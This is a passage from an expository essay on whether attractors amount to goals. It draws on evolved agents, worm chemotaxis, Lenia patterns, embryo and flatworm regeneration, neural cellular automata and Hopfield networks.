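The angle between the vehicle's heading and the lamp converges, so the attractor can't belong to the vehicle alone. If someone moves the lamp, the vehicle ends up facing a different way. In an evenly lit room, it keeps whatever heading it has. Other vehicles can also be part of the environment. *Braitenberg Vehicles as Developmental Neurosimulation* reports that simulated vehicles can jam in crowds, slowing or stopping even though each one's wiring would otherwise keep it moving.

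But a coupled attractor isn't evidence of a goal. The ball's resting place also depends on both the ball and the dish.

*Self-organized attractoring in locomoting animals and robots* (Sándor and Gros, 2024) describes a more demanding kind of coupling, in which the robot's movement disappears when its controller is cut off from its body and surroundings. One simulated robot is a barrel with two weights that slide along rods inside it. Each weight's controller measures the weight's position, calculates a target position from it, and pushes the weight with a force proportional to the difference. The target moves as the weight moves, and the two meet only when the robot is at rest. The forces pushing the weights toward their targets keep the barrel rolling. Sándor and Gros compare this to a donkey walking after a carrot that hangs from a pole on its own back.

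Each of this robot's controllers has a reference value and a comparator, but neither reference value represents rolling, so finding a comparator isn't enough to predict what the whole system will do. In the basic version of the controller, if each actuator reached its target instantly, the environment would have no influence and the equations would have only resting states.

### An agent that catches circles

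Braitenberg's vehicles are easy to understand because their wiring is so simple. Evolved agents are harder, because a search procedure sets their wiring and someone then has to work out what it does. Many of them use a continuous-time recurrent neural network, in which each neuron's state s changes according to

τᵢ sᵢ' = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

The time constant τ determines how slowly the neuron responds, and I is its input from outside the network. The sum adds the outputs of the other neurons, and the neuron's own output if it connects to itself, each multiplied by the strength w of its connection. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps every output between 0 and 1. The bias θ determines where the output rises, and the gain g determines how steeply.

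With a constant input, the activity of an unconnected neuron approaches that input. It follows the same equation as von Bertalanffy's tank, with an inflow of I/τ and a loss rate of 1/τ. Connections between neurons allow several resting states or rhythms, and the network's response to an input can then depend on what happened earlier.

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer (2003) analysed a simulated agent that moves left and right while objects fall towards it one at a time. Its circular body is 30 units wide. Seven rays fan out from it over 30 degrees, and each ray excites its own sensory neuron when it meets an object, more strongly when the object is closer. The sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also connect to one another and drive two motor neurons that push in opposite directions. The wiring is the same on the left as on the right.

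An evolutionary search set the connections, biases and time constants. It gave agents higher scores for finishing directly under circles and far from diamonds, and averaged each agent's score over 24 falls. Seven of 14 runs produced agents that scored above 90 per cent. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 falls and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 falls from random positions.

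This agent first moves under the object, whatever its shape, and then swings from side to side beneath it. The swings shrink until the agent stops if the object is a circle, but widen until it leaves if the object is a diamond. The circle would fit exactly inside the diamond, so the shapes differ only in their corners, and the agent responds mainly to the width that the side corners add. It catches a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because the set-up is symmetrical and nothing pushes the agent to either side.

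### Looking for the decision

To find out when the agent decides, Beer swapped the object for the other shape during its fall. The effect depended irregularly on the timing of the swap. With a circle, the agent was largely committed to a catch during its first swing, uncommitted during later swings, and committed again each time it reversed. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to say the agent has decided before it has almost finished acting.

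He also held objects still at different heights:

| Height of object | Response to a circle | Response to a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 175 or 200 | Centres itself underneath | Centres itself underneath |
| 100 to 150 | Swings from side to side | Swings faster |
| 75 | Centres itself underneath | Moves away |
| 50 | Moves away | Centres itself underneath |

In the last row, the agent does the reverse of what it evolved to do. An object normally reaches a height of 50 only after the agent has centred itself under a circle or moved away from a diamond, so selection never acted on its behaviour in this situation. If the agent had a general goal of being under circles, it should have stayed under one at 50 as well as at 75.

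The catch isn't strictly an attractor of the coupled system either. That system has 16 variables: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. It has no resting state because the object never stops falling, so Beer calculated how fast the agent would eventually move if the object were held at each position. At some positions the agent would move back under the object, at others it would move away, and in a central region it would stop.

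The neurons respond with a delay, so the agent overshoots the middle, comes back and overshoots again. Under a circle, it usually runs out of this "neuronal inertia" inside the central region and stays there. Under a diamond, the positions that send it away cover a larger area, so it leaves the central region before it can settle. Timing also explains the agent's mistakes. Beer compared a caught circle, a missed circle, an avoided diamond and a wrongly caught diamond as each passed through the central region. In all four cases the network was heading for a state of no movement, but it reached that state only in the two catches.

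Beer's predictions from this account came true. The agent unexpectedly caught some objects about 40 units wide, nearly as wide as a diamond, and Beer traced this to the central region trapping the agent one swing earlier. He predicted that the agent would catch still wider diamonds on even earlier swings, and found that it caught those between about 48 and 54 units wide and those 59 or wider. A stored rule to avoid wide things wouldn't explain those catches. He also correctly predicted that briefly cutting one connection between two interneurons as the agent entered the central region would make it avoid circles.

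### A worm that follows salt

The worm *C. elegans* can steer towards salt by a method called klinotaxis. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) explains that the worm swings its head from side to side as it crawls and compares the concentration over successive swings, rather than measuring a difference across its body. If there is more salt on the left, the worm bends further left. The worm uses one sensor at two moments to make the comparison that the vehicle makes with two sensors.

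Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, modelled klinotaxis in the worm C. elegans using its connectome, the map of connections between its neurons. They searched the map for routes from the neurons that sense chemicals to those that move the neck, then pruned them to a minimal circuit. According to *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, the circuit has four classes of neuron, and a rhythmic input to the motor neurons produces the head swings. The map doesn't give the strength of every connection or whether it excites or inhibits, so they used evolutionary searches to find values that reproduced the worm's behaviour.

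Many sets of values worked. Similarly, in a later model, described in *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk* (2022), 108 of 300 evolved networks met the standard for success. So a successful model shows that a circuit of this kind is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the worm uses those particular values.

The earlier model shows that a worm can steer towards salt by climbing a gradient, without a stored reference value, because the dish determines where the peak is. But real worms remember the concentration at which they were raised and prefer it, a finding that Hironaka and Sumi (2025) start from in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*. Two worms raised at different concentrations could therefore head for different places in the same dish, which is like turning the dial on the powered cart.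 This is good evidence that the worm stores something that works as a reference value, perhaps in the strength of its synapses.

### Patterns that turn away from hidden regions

The moving patterns in Lenia have neither wires nor a separate body. Lenia is a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each cell takes a weighted average U of the values around it, and a fixed growth function G turns that average into an increase or decrease:

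new value = old value + Δt × G(U)

The result can't go below 0 or above 1. Some rules and starting arrangements produce patterns that keep their shape as they travel.

Cool and colleagues hid regions of the grid by leaving the cells in them out of the average. If a fifth of the weight falls on hidden cells, each visible cell counts for a quarter more. A hidden region therefore doesn't affect nearby cells the way an empty one would.

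They placed four patterns from an existing catalogue at the centre of ten environments, facing each of 360 directions in turn. This gave 3,600 runs per pattern, each lasting up to 2,000 steps. O2u survived longest on average. It travelled straight until the cells' field of view overlapped a hidden region, then turned away, most effectively if it approached at an angle. K6s often followed the edge of a region. K4s also skirted edges, but after some head-on encounters it changed into a pulsating shape and came out travelling the other way. S1s usually died on contact.

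To find out why the patterns differed, Cool and colleagues hid a three-by-three block of cells at each point of a pattern's body, one point at a time, and recorded the effect. In O2u, the points where a block killed the pattern lay behind points where a block turned it, so an approaching hidden region usually turned O2u before it could kill it. In S1s, a block at most points along the front edge killed the pattern. No block killed K6s, but some permanently changed its form or made it grow without limit, and its turns were comparatively weak.

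### Shape recovers but heading does not

Cool and colleagues use the term "partial equifinality" for cases where a disturbed pattern returns to its original shape from many deformed ones, but its final heading depends on the disturbance. They measured recovery by sorting the values of a pattern's active cells and comparing the list with the undisturbed pattern's list. This ignores where the cells are, so two different shapes could in principle match, but they report that it reliably separated the outcomes they cared about.

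A ball can be partially equifinal too. Suppose the ball in thick oil lies in a long, level gutter whose sides are as steep as the dish's. A diagonal tap that gives it 12 cm per second both across and along the gutter sends it 3 cm up the side and 4 cm along. It slides back to the bottom of the gutter but stays 4 cm further along, because no slope pushes it back lengthwise.

Avoidance requires a link between shape and heading, so that a disturbance to the pattern's shape also changes its heading. Freedom to change heading isn't enough. S1s could also travel in any direction, but disturbances seldom turned it. The gutter would have a similar link if slanted grooves ran up its sides. A purely sideways tap would then also move the ball lengthwise, and a harder tap would generally move it further.

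Large turns occurred only when a pattern took a long time to recover and became badly distorted on the way, but many such recoveries produced little turning. The places where disturbances caused the largest turns were next to those where they were lethal. Cool and colleagues infer that the disturbances behind the largest turns pushed the pattern close to the edge of its basin of attraction, beyond which it would have died or become something else. Systems often recover slowly near such an edge, as a ball lingers when it almost reaches the crest of the rim, and a slow recovery gives a lopsided pattern more time to turn.

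That is a plausible explanation, but they did not map the edge, which would be very hard with so many possible states. Measuring heading only in patterns that recovered may also exaggerate the tendency to turn away, since a pattern that turned further into a hidden region would be more likely to die. They tested only four patterns that don't normally pulsate, with one kind of disturbance, and they don't know why only some rules link shape to heading.

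They also acknowledge that the turns could have gone the other way. Recovering a shape does not require a pattern to turn away from danger, just as the grooves in the gutter could slant either way. The avoidance helps O2u survive, but O2u did not acquire it for that reason.

In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025), Gautier Hamon and colleagues searched for rules that produce patterns able to keep their form and move among obstacles. If one of these patterns gets round an obstacle, the search helps explain why it can, much as selection explains why Beer's agent catches circles. Cool and colleagues did no such search, so their result is better evidence that avoidance can be a by-product of stability. Neither approach requires a pattern to store a representation of its proper shape.

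### Is the goal in the wiring?

A control theorist could reply that these agents do contain reference values, spread through their wiring as the Watt governor's is spread through its parts. The clearest case is the vehicle, which turns until the two readings are equal because its two wires are equally strong. Halving the strength of the wire from the left sensor shifts the final bearing by 18 degrees, just as the filter did, so the wiring sets the reference value.

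The reply is right about the vehicle, because the vehicle's wiring acts on a sensed signal, unlike the shape of a dish. But the vehicle controls only its bearing, not its distance from the lamp. It speeds up as it gets closer, so it will hit the lamp unless something stops it.

The reply fits Beer's agent only in part. Under a distant object, equal inputs on the left and right could serve as its reference value. One could test this by changing the bias of one motor neuron and checking whether the agent settles off-centre by a consistent amount. But whether it catches or leaves the object depends on height, width and the timing of the agent's swings, and no single value in the wiring seems to determine the outcome. In Lenia, each cell's growth depends on how the average of its surroundings compares with values built into the growth function, but those values do not concern the shape of the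 whole pattern.

Beer is sceptical about representations, meaning inner states that stand for things outside the agent. He found no circle detectors or corner detectors, no combination of interneurons that stood for the object's width, and no straightforward neural counterpart of the decision. The interneurons were active at several points as both circles and diamonds fell. He argues that an agent needs only internal state to respond differently to the same input, and few people would call every internal state a representation. His successful predictions support this view of the one agent he studied, but he says nobody has yet shown how far the results generalise.

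Clark (2004), in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, doubts that the approach extends to people. A child playing the circle game might know at once that a move was wrong but be unable to stop. Someone can read a "Do Not Flush" sign, understand it, and flush anyway. Clark suggests that explaining such cases may require an inner representation of the goal that failed to control the action. He also objects to treating a decision as an irreversible commitment, because people make firm decisions and then change them. His argument doesn't show that Beer's agent represents anything, since its behaviour is the only evidence of its judgement, but it does identify something the agent lacks.

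Barandiaran and Rama accept that goals are attractors but deny that every attractor is a goal. If every attractor were a goal, no agent could fail, because wherever it ended up would have been its goal, and every living thing's ultimate goal would be to die. A goal must also stop being an attractor once the agent has achieved it. They compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic blanket, where the ball's weight reshapes the slopes that guide it. The agent in this comparison is the whole process that shapes the blanket, rather than the ball.

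They therefore look at how an action begins, adapts and ends. After a success, the agent should move on to something else that matters to it. After a failure, it should adjust, try another method or give up in a way that affects what it does next. The vehicle fails the success condition because it keeps driving at the lamp when it arrives. Beer's agent wasn't tested on this, since each trial ends when the object reaches it. Barandiaran and Rama would exclude both anyway, because they tie real goals to a network of habits that maintains itself.

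Their account still comes close to requiring a comparison. They say that an agent must be sensitive throughout to how close it is to meeting the conditions for success, although no part of it has to encode those conditions explicitly. So they disagree with control theorists more about whether a goal-directed agent must store the goal as a separate value than about whether it registers its distance from the goal.

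Their main example, a mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months, provides evidence for both Beer's and Clark's views. An experimenter hides a toy at place A at least three times, and each time the infant finds it. The experimenter then hides it at B in full view, and after a few seconds the infant reaches for A. Infants do much better if they stand for the B trials instead of sitting. That is hard to explain if a stored location alone guides the reach, and it suggests that posture and repeated movement help shape the attractor. But infants don't reliably make the mistake when they only have to look for the toy, so they may have information about its location that doesn't guide their reaching.

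## Does a developing embryo seek a target shape or settle into one?

Driesch's halved sea urchin embryos grew into whole larvae, and biologists still explain that kind of recovery in two ways. In the attractor explanation, genes switch one another on and off, tissues push and pull on one another, and the embryo settles into a stable form. In the target explanation, the tissues hold a record of the form they should have, detect departures from it, and keep changing until they match it.

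### Waddington's valleys

In 1942 the British embryologist Conrad Waddington introduced the word canalisation for the tendency of development to reach the same result despite small differences in genes or surroundings. In *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957), he pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a slope with valleys that fork, where each branch ends at a different type of tissue.

Unlike a bowl, the valley stabilises the ball's path as well as its endpoint. A ball knocked up the side of its valley rolls back to the valley floor, but further down than where it left. A hard knock near a fork may move it permanently into the neighbouring valley.

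Waddington drew the slope as a sheet held in shape by ropes from below, with genes as the pegs anchoring the ropes, so natural selection could reshape the valleys. In an experiment published in 1953, he heated fruit fly pupae, and some grew wings with a broken or missing crossvein. He bred from those flies, and after about fourteen generations a few lacked the vein even without heating. The original stock already contained most of the genetic differences this required, but canalisation had kept nearly all the flies' wings alike.

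Two genes are enough to make two valleys. Suppose the product of each gene blocks the other gene, and let x and y be the amounts of the two products. In suitable units,

x' = 4/(1 + y²) − x

y' = 4/(1 + x²) − y

Each equation describes von Bertalanffy's tank, except that the other substance reduces the inflow. The circuit has two attractors, one at x = 3.73 and y = 0.27 and the other with these amounts swapped. It also has a fixed point at x = y = 1.38, but almost any nudge moves the circuit away from it.

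The cell settles into the state rich in whichever product is more plentiful at the start. If a cell is in the x-rich state and 3 units of y are added, x is still more plentiful and the cell returns to its original state. If 4 units are added, y becomes more plentiful, and the cell moves to the y-rich state and stays there. This brief treatment has a permanent effect without changing either gene. The circuit therefore has a memory, but no part of it compares its current state with a target.

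### Two chemicals and one cell type

The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that cell types are attractors in large networks of genes. Sui Huang and colleagues tested this in 2005 on a line of immature human blood cells that can turn into cells resembling neutrophils, a common type of white blood cell. According to *Decomposition of gene expression state space trajectories*, which reanalyses their data, they used dimethyl sulfoxide, a solvent, and all-trans retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin A.

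Huang and colleagues followed the activity of 2,773 genes, so each measurement was a point in a 2,773-dimensional space. The two chemicals sent the cells along different paths, which then converged on a common state.

An attractor would produce this result, but two paths are a small sample of the possible directions in such a space. The chemicals were also present while the cells changed, so they may have helped to determine the end state. Still, it seems unlikely that two such different substances each created the same end state from scratch. Later measurements of single cells from this line also support the attractor reading. As the cells responded to the solvent, each switched abruptly from a low to a high level of a marker protein, although the population average rose gradually. The dose needed for the switch also depended on the cells' history, as it would in a circuit with two stable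 states.

Huang (2008) uses the same picture to explain an odd feature of reprogramming, in which researchers turn a specialised cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Few cells make the change, yet those that do reliably acquire the stem cell's complicated set of features. If the stem-cell state is a valley in a rugged landscape, most cells fail to cross the ridges around it, and any that cross roll the rest of the way.

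These results concern which type each cell becomes. A face or a tail also needs its cells in the right places, and tissue mechanics helps put them there. A tissue's stiffness affects how quickly its cells move past one another and which genes they express, and those genes in turn affect the stiffness. A tissue with this feedback could settle into a stable shape as well as stable cell types.

### Target morphology

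Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, is the best-known advocate of the view that a developing embryo seeks a target shape. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes an animal's target morphology as "the setpoint for anatomical homeostasis". *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, 2017) defines target morphology as the anatomical arrangement that, once reached, stops regenerative growth and extensive remodelling.

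That definition fits both readings, because a ball also stops when it reaches the bottom of its dish. Using the word "setpoint" makes the stronger claim that something represents the right arrangement separately from the body's present shape.

Deer antlers provide some evidence of a separate record. A wound to a branched antler can lead to an extra point at the same place in later years, even though the deer has shed the injured antler. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* infers that cells in the scalp remember where the wound was. The deer must retain some trace of the wound, but it could be a local change in how the antler grows rather than a plan that the deer's tissues compare with the growing antler.

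*Bioelectric networks*, another of Levin's papers, describes newts with abnormally large cells whose kidney tubules are still the usual size because fewer cells make up the wall. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around to form the tube. This is more impressive than a ball taking a new path to the bottom, because the newt reaches the same result by a different mechanism. But if a physical or chemical constraint fixes the tubule's size, either mechanism could produce that size without anything measuring the tubule.

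### Tadpoles that correct their faces

In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) caused facial defects in frog embryos, then tracked landmarks on the tadpoles' faces as they grew and compared them with those of normal tadpoles. Over the first few months, misshapen and misplaced jaws and gill arches became nearly normal. The displaced parts moved in ways they don't in normal tadpoles. Vandenberg and colleagues suggested that facial structures detect their position relative to nearby organs and adjust it.

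The unusual movements rule out a fixed programme in which each organ travels a set distance in a set direction, since displaced organs would then finish out of place. The movements could still result from settling, because a ball released from an unusual spot also takes an unusual path. *Bioelectric networks* compares the organs to travellers that get past traps where a less competent traveller would be stuck. But an organ that reaches its place may not have met any traps on the way.

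Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared defects that tadpoles correct with defects that they don't. They exposed some embryos to thioridazine and others to ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, then moved them to clean water. They measured 24 to 30 animals per group when the tadpoles began to feed and again later, before metamorphosis.

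Both drugs initially made mouth angles strongly abnormal. By the later stage, the thioridazine group's angles matched those of untreated tadpoles, while the ivermectin group's mouths had become even narrower. The ivermectin group's eyes were normally proportioned at the first measurement but not at the second. Recovery after thioridazine was incomplete, since two of the jaw cartilages still differed from normal. Jones and colleagues counted a feature as corrected once it no longer differed significantly from the untreated group, but with so few animals, a small remaining defect can fail to reach significance.

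On the attractor reading, the drugs could have had different results because ivermectin pushed the face out of its basin of attraction or changed the landscape. On the target reading, ivermectin stopped the tadpole from detecting the defect or acting on it. Jones and colleagues lean towards the target reading, because the ivermectin tadpoles had too few peripheral nerves and the thioridazine tadpoles had too many. They suggest that nerves may help start the correction, but say it is unclear how a tadpole detects a defect. The drugs also differ in many other effects, so comparing them can't isolate the role of the nerves. Restoring the nerves without directly altering the face would be a better test.

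One result complicates the idea of a single target for the whole face. In the thioridazine group, a muscle under the jaw recovered well, but the matching cartilage did not fully recover. Perhaps every tissue receives the same error signal and some are less able to respond, but we would also expect this result if each tissue settles separately.

### Flatworms that regrow two heads

A piece of a planarian flatworm can regrow into a complete worm. Durant and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical planarians and put the middle pieces in dilute octanol for about three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions, which disturbs the pattern of voltages across the worm's cells. The octanol washes out of the tissue within about a day.

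Of 593 treated pieces, 25 per cent grew a head at each end, 72 per cent grew into normal-looking worms, and about 3 per cent had no eyes. Durant and colleagues then removed both heads from 100 of the two-headed worms and left the middle pieces in plain water. All 100 regrew two heads, and two-headed worms kept doing so after further cuts over several months.

The normal-looking worms had changed too. When the experimenters cut 155 of them again in plain water, 23 per cent regrew two heads, which untreated pieces of that size never do. Durant and colleagues call the normal-looking worms "cryptic". After a second octanol treatment, 24.5 per cent of 439 cryptic worms regrew two heads, nearly the same proportion.

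A change to the genome is a poor explanation for these results. Octanol isn't known to cause mutations in these worms, neighbouring pieces of the same worm could develop differently, and a second drug reversed the effect in some worms. That drug, SCH-28080, makes the inside of cells more negative. Of 102 two-headed worms that Durant and colleagues cut and treated with it, 34 per cent regrew a single head and kept regrowing one through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 controls stayed two-headed. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, the same drug can leave ordinary planarians with no head, so it may have just suppressed one of the two heads. But suppression during one round of growth wouldn't explain why the worms also regrew one head in later rounds.

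The cryptic worms had the usual pattern of stem cells and of the head and tail genes that Durant and colleagues checked. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that cells in part of their tail end were less negative inside than usual, as cells in a head are. The comparison included only cryptic worms that later regrew two heads, so it can't show whether the voltage predicts which ones will. The dye also reveals only the outermost cell layers.

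### A stored body plan or a switch?

Durant and colleagues read the voltage pattern as a memory of the shape to build, but they also call it a "bistable pattern memory switch". The two-gene circuit is a bistable switch too, and it stores no plan. *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals* (Durant, Bischof and colleagues, 2019) describes a gene circuit that gives the two ends of a cut piece different identities, partly through mutual repression. *Bioelectric gene and reaction networks* (2017) models networks in which voltages and chemical reactions affect each other. Some of these networks keep a voltage after its cause is gone, and one reproduces key features of flatworm regeneration. On this rival reading, octanol pushes each end of the piece towards one of two stable states, head or tail, and the worm's overall shape follows.

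The experiment, however, produced three lasting kinds of worm, so two stable states for the whole worm aren't enough. Ordinary worms always regrow one head, and two-headed worms always regrow two. Cryptic worms regrow two heads about a quarter of the time and otherwise stay cryptic. If someone followed one piece from each of 100 cryptic worms through five rounds of cutting, about 24 would still look normal. A model of switching therefore needs a third lasting state, close enough to a boundary for chance to push a quarter of the pieces across it.

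The cryptic worms are harder to explain on the target reading. If they stored a two-headed plan, they should regrow two heads every time. They should also start growing the missing second head at once. Instead they keep a single head for weeks until someone cuts them, whereas a thermostat responds as soon as its dial is turned. The tissues may compare the body with its plan only after an injury, but the experiment provides no independent evidence for this.

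A second species of planarian can also regrow different heads from one genome. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that a brief dose of octanol after decapitation can produce heads shaped like those of other species, and that a simulation of the cells reproduces the changes. Several attractors would produce a handful of distinct shapes, but so would a memory that could hold any of several targets.

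### A picture that regrows

Neural cellular automata show how much regrowth is possible without reference to a target. Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo, Eyvind Niklasson and Levin introduced the best-known version in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020). Like Lenia, it is a grid of cells that all follow one local rule, but its rule is a small neural network. From a single starting cell, the grid grows a picture, such as a lizard.

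Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one gives its opacity, and the other 12 have no meaning fixed in advance. At every step, about half the cells, chosen at random, change according to

new state = old state + f(own state, left–right difference, up–down difference)

The differences are between the cells immediately around it, and f is the neural network, which has about 8,000 adjustable weights.

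During training, a program runs the grid for 64 to 96 steps, measures how much each pixel differs from the target picture, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. The first rules grew the lizard, but it often decayed or overgrew afterwards because training had not measured error beyond those steps. Mordvintsev and colleagues then started many training runs from grids that had already grown, which penalised any drift and turned the picture into an attractor. When they also erased parts of some grids before a run, the resulting rules could regrow large missing pieces.

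The training program includes a comparator, but it plays no part once training ends. After that, no cell has access to the picture or to a measure of the error. The rule contains enough information to make a lizard, as a recipe does for a cake, but nothing checks the result against it. The return of the whole picture is therefore passive convergence, as with the sorted arrays. Natural selection could have shaped embryos in a similar way, by favouring growth rules whose attractors are healthy bodies.

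In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), Randazzo and colleagues took a rule trained to grow a lizard and, without changing the rule, altered its signals by multiplying each cell's state values by a fixed matrix at every step. With a suitable matrix, the lizard grew without a tail. The signals affected the final shape even though no part of the grid stored a plan of it. Similarly, when a flatworm grows a second head after its voltages are changed, this shows that voltage affects the outcome, but not that the voltage pattern is a stored plan. Neither result shows that real embryos lack such a plan.

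### Does the language of goals help?

In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that biologists gain nothing by treating all organisms as agents. They attribute organisms' seemingly goal-directed behavior to natural selection and the feedback mechanisms it produces, and in a few species to mental representations. They see nothing left for a general concept of agency to explain. Like Barandiaran and Rama, they deny that every attractor is a goal. They describe what others call a cell's choices as multistability, the presence of several attractors, which some purely chemical reactions also have.

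Their most useful demand is that a goal correspond to some detectable feature of a system other than the outcome of its behaviour. Saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing it doesn't predict when healing will fail.

They mainly object to a kind of agency that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain, and Levin's target morphology doesn't have to be that. It is supposed to be a physical pattern that drugs can rewrite, so finding it would meet their demand. Their appeal to selection also leaves open whether an embryo seeks a target shape. Selection may explain why a flatworm normally regrows one head, and they could call the second head a misfire, like insects laying eggs on car bonnets as if they were water. But selection could have produced either a mechanism that compares the body with a stored plan or one that merely settles into a shape.

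The science writer Philip Ball argues in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error. He sees agency as a phenomenon that needs explaining, like photosynthesis, rather than a rival to mechanisms or selection. Natural selection gave animals hunger, but we still have to find out how hunger works. Knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares doesn't let us predict which way a particular hare will turn. Ball is right, though DiFrisco and Gawne also leave such questions to the study of mechanisms. He and they still disagree about whether the mechanisms he groups under "agency" have enough in common to justify a single theory.

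Ball also argues that biologists already assume goals when they describe how cells correct errors, because an error requires a standard. When a cell copies DNA, the old strand serves as both template and standard, and the copying machinery tends to remove a new base that doesn't pair with it. An embryo has no obvious template for its shape, so this example can't settle whether the embryo has a target.

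The philosopher Fermín Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, sets two requirements for a scientific account of agency, which he calls causal location and explanatory indispensability. A stored body plan would partly meet them if researchers could locate it and show that they can't explain regrowth without it. In Quanta Magazine (2026), DiFrisco repeated his objection that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all life risks implying a hidden self-awareness. His warning about the word is fair, but it doesn't count against setpoints, since a thermostat has one without being aware of anything.

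### A false report of shape

An experiment could separate the readings by altering a signal that reports shape while leaving the shape intact, as a candle under a thermostat alters the reading but not the room. Suppose the jaw of a tadpole does register its distance from nearby organs, as Vandenberg and colleagues propose. An experimenter would take a tadpole with a normal face and make the signal report that the jaw is 0.2 mm too far to the left. If the tissue can still remodel and the correction is strong, the readings predict different results:

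| What positions the jaw | Report of 0.2 mm | Report of 0.4 mm | After the false report ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a target | Moves about 0.2 mm right | Moves about 0.4 mm right | Moves back |
| Settling that doesn't use the signal | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| A switch between stable forms | Stays, or jumps to another form | More likely to jump | Keeps the new form if it jumped |

If the jaw shifted in proportion to a false signal, and returned to that shifted position after a nudge, that would be good evidence of control. This experiment isn't possible yet because nobody has identified the signal.

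The cryptic flatworms come closest, because their voltages changed while their visible shape stayed normal. But the head-like voltage in the tail doesn't act like a false sensor reading. If a controller detected a head already there, it wouldn't need to grow one after a cut, yet a quarter of the worms grew one. If the voltage belongs to a control loop at all, it acts more like the dial than the sensor, and the switch interpretation explains it without a loop.

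A better test in flatworms would supply a headless piece with whatever signal a finished head gives off. In a similar experiment in the 1950s, the French zoologist Théodore Lender kept beheaded planarians in water containing crushed heads and reported that they regrew their brains less well. Crushed tissue may simply be harmful, so the test needs a purified signal and a check that other parts still regrow normally. If only the head failed to grow, that would show that its growth depends on a signal of whether a head is present. The signal could still act as a local shut-off, like the float valve in a cistern, without any plan of the whole body.

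## Are the attractors of recurrent networks and language models goals?

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that can complete a stored pattern from a damaged copy. The network is recurrent, meaning that its units feed their outputs back to one another, so its activity can keep changing after the input stops, until it settles into an attractor. Trained recurrent networks also have attractors, and researchers have reported similar convergence in language models that take their own output as input. Whether any of these end states is a goal depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

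### Recovering a stored pattern

Each unit i in a Hopfield network has a value sᵢ of +1 or −1. The connection between two units has the same strength in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. Units update one at a time. A unit adds up the other units' values, each multiplied by the strength w of the connection, and takes the sign of the total:

sᵢ ← sign(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ)

Suppose eight units have to store two patterns:

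A: + + + + − − − −

B: + + − − + + − −

Hopfield's rule sets the connection between two units by adding 1 for each pattern in which they have the same value and subtracting 1 for each in which they differ. Units 1 and 2 match in both patterns, so their connection is 2. Units 1 and 7 differ in both, which gives −2. Units 1 and 3 match in A but not in B, which gives 0.

Suppose the network starts at A, but with unit 1 wrong. Unit 1 has non-zero connections only to units 2, 7 and 8, so its total is 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 6, and it switches to +1. Every other unit's total already agrees with its value, so the network reaches A whatever the order of updates. The same happens if any other single unit is wrong.

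Hopfield also gave the network an energy:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Whenever a unit switches, the energy falls by twice the size of that unit's total. Here it falls by 12, from −12 to −24. Eight units have only 256 possible arrangements, so the energy can't fall forever and the units must eventually stop switching.

The recovery is equifinal, but nothing in the network compares its present pattern with A. Each unit responds only to its own total input, and the same connections store both patterns. They also create two attractors that nobody stored, the reverses of A and B. When units 1 and 2 both start wrong, the network ends at A if either of them updates first, but at the reverse of B if unit 7 or 8 updates first.

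Pattern A is a memory. It could still serve as a goal if another device read it and acted to bring about what it represents, but recovering the pattern is not evidence that this happens.

### Finding attractors in trained networks

Hopfield's attractors are easy to find because someone put them there. In most networks training sets the connections, and someone then has to work out what they do. David Sussillo and Omri Barak described a general method for this in *Opening the black box* (2013). If F(h) is how fast the network's activity changes when it is in state h, the method searches for states that make

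q(h) = ½ |F(h)|²

as small as possible. The activity doesn't change at all where q is zero, and it lingers where q is very small. Sussillo and Barak called the latter slow points. Near each fixed or slow point they replaced the network's equations with linear ones, which predict whether a small disturbance in a given direction will grow or shrink.

A single unit is enough to show what this reveals. Let its activity h change at each step according to

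next h = tanh(2h + u)

where u is the input and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Without input, the fixed points are 0, 0.96 and −0.96. A small disturbance near 0 doubles at each step, while one near 0.96 or −0.96 shrinks to about 17 per cent of its size. The two outer points are therefore attractors. If the unit is at 0.96 and receives an input of −1 for one step, it drops to 0.72 and then climbs back. An input of −3 takes it to −0.80, from where it settles at −0.96. The unit holds a choice, because its state records which way the last strong input pushed it.

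Sussillo and Barak trained a larger network to hold three such choices at once, which requires eight stable states. They also analysed a network that produced sine waves at a frequency set by its input and another that averaged its last two inputs. They could infer how each network worked from its fixed and slow points.

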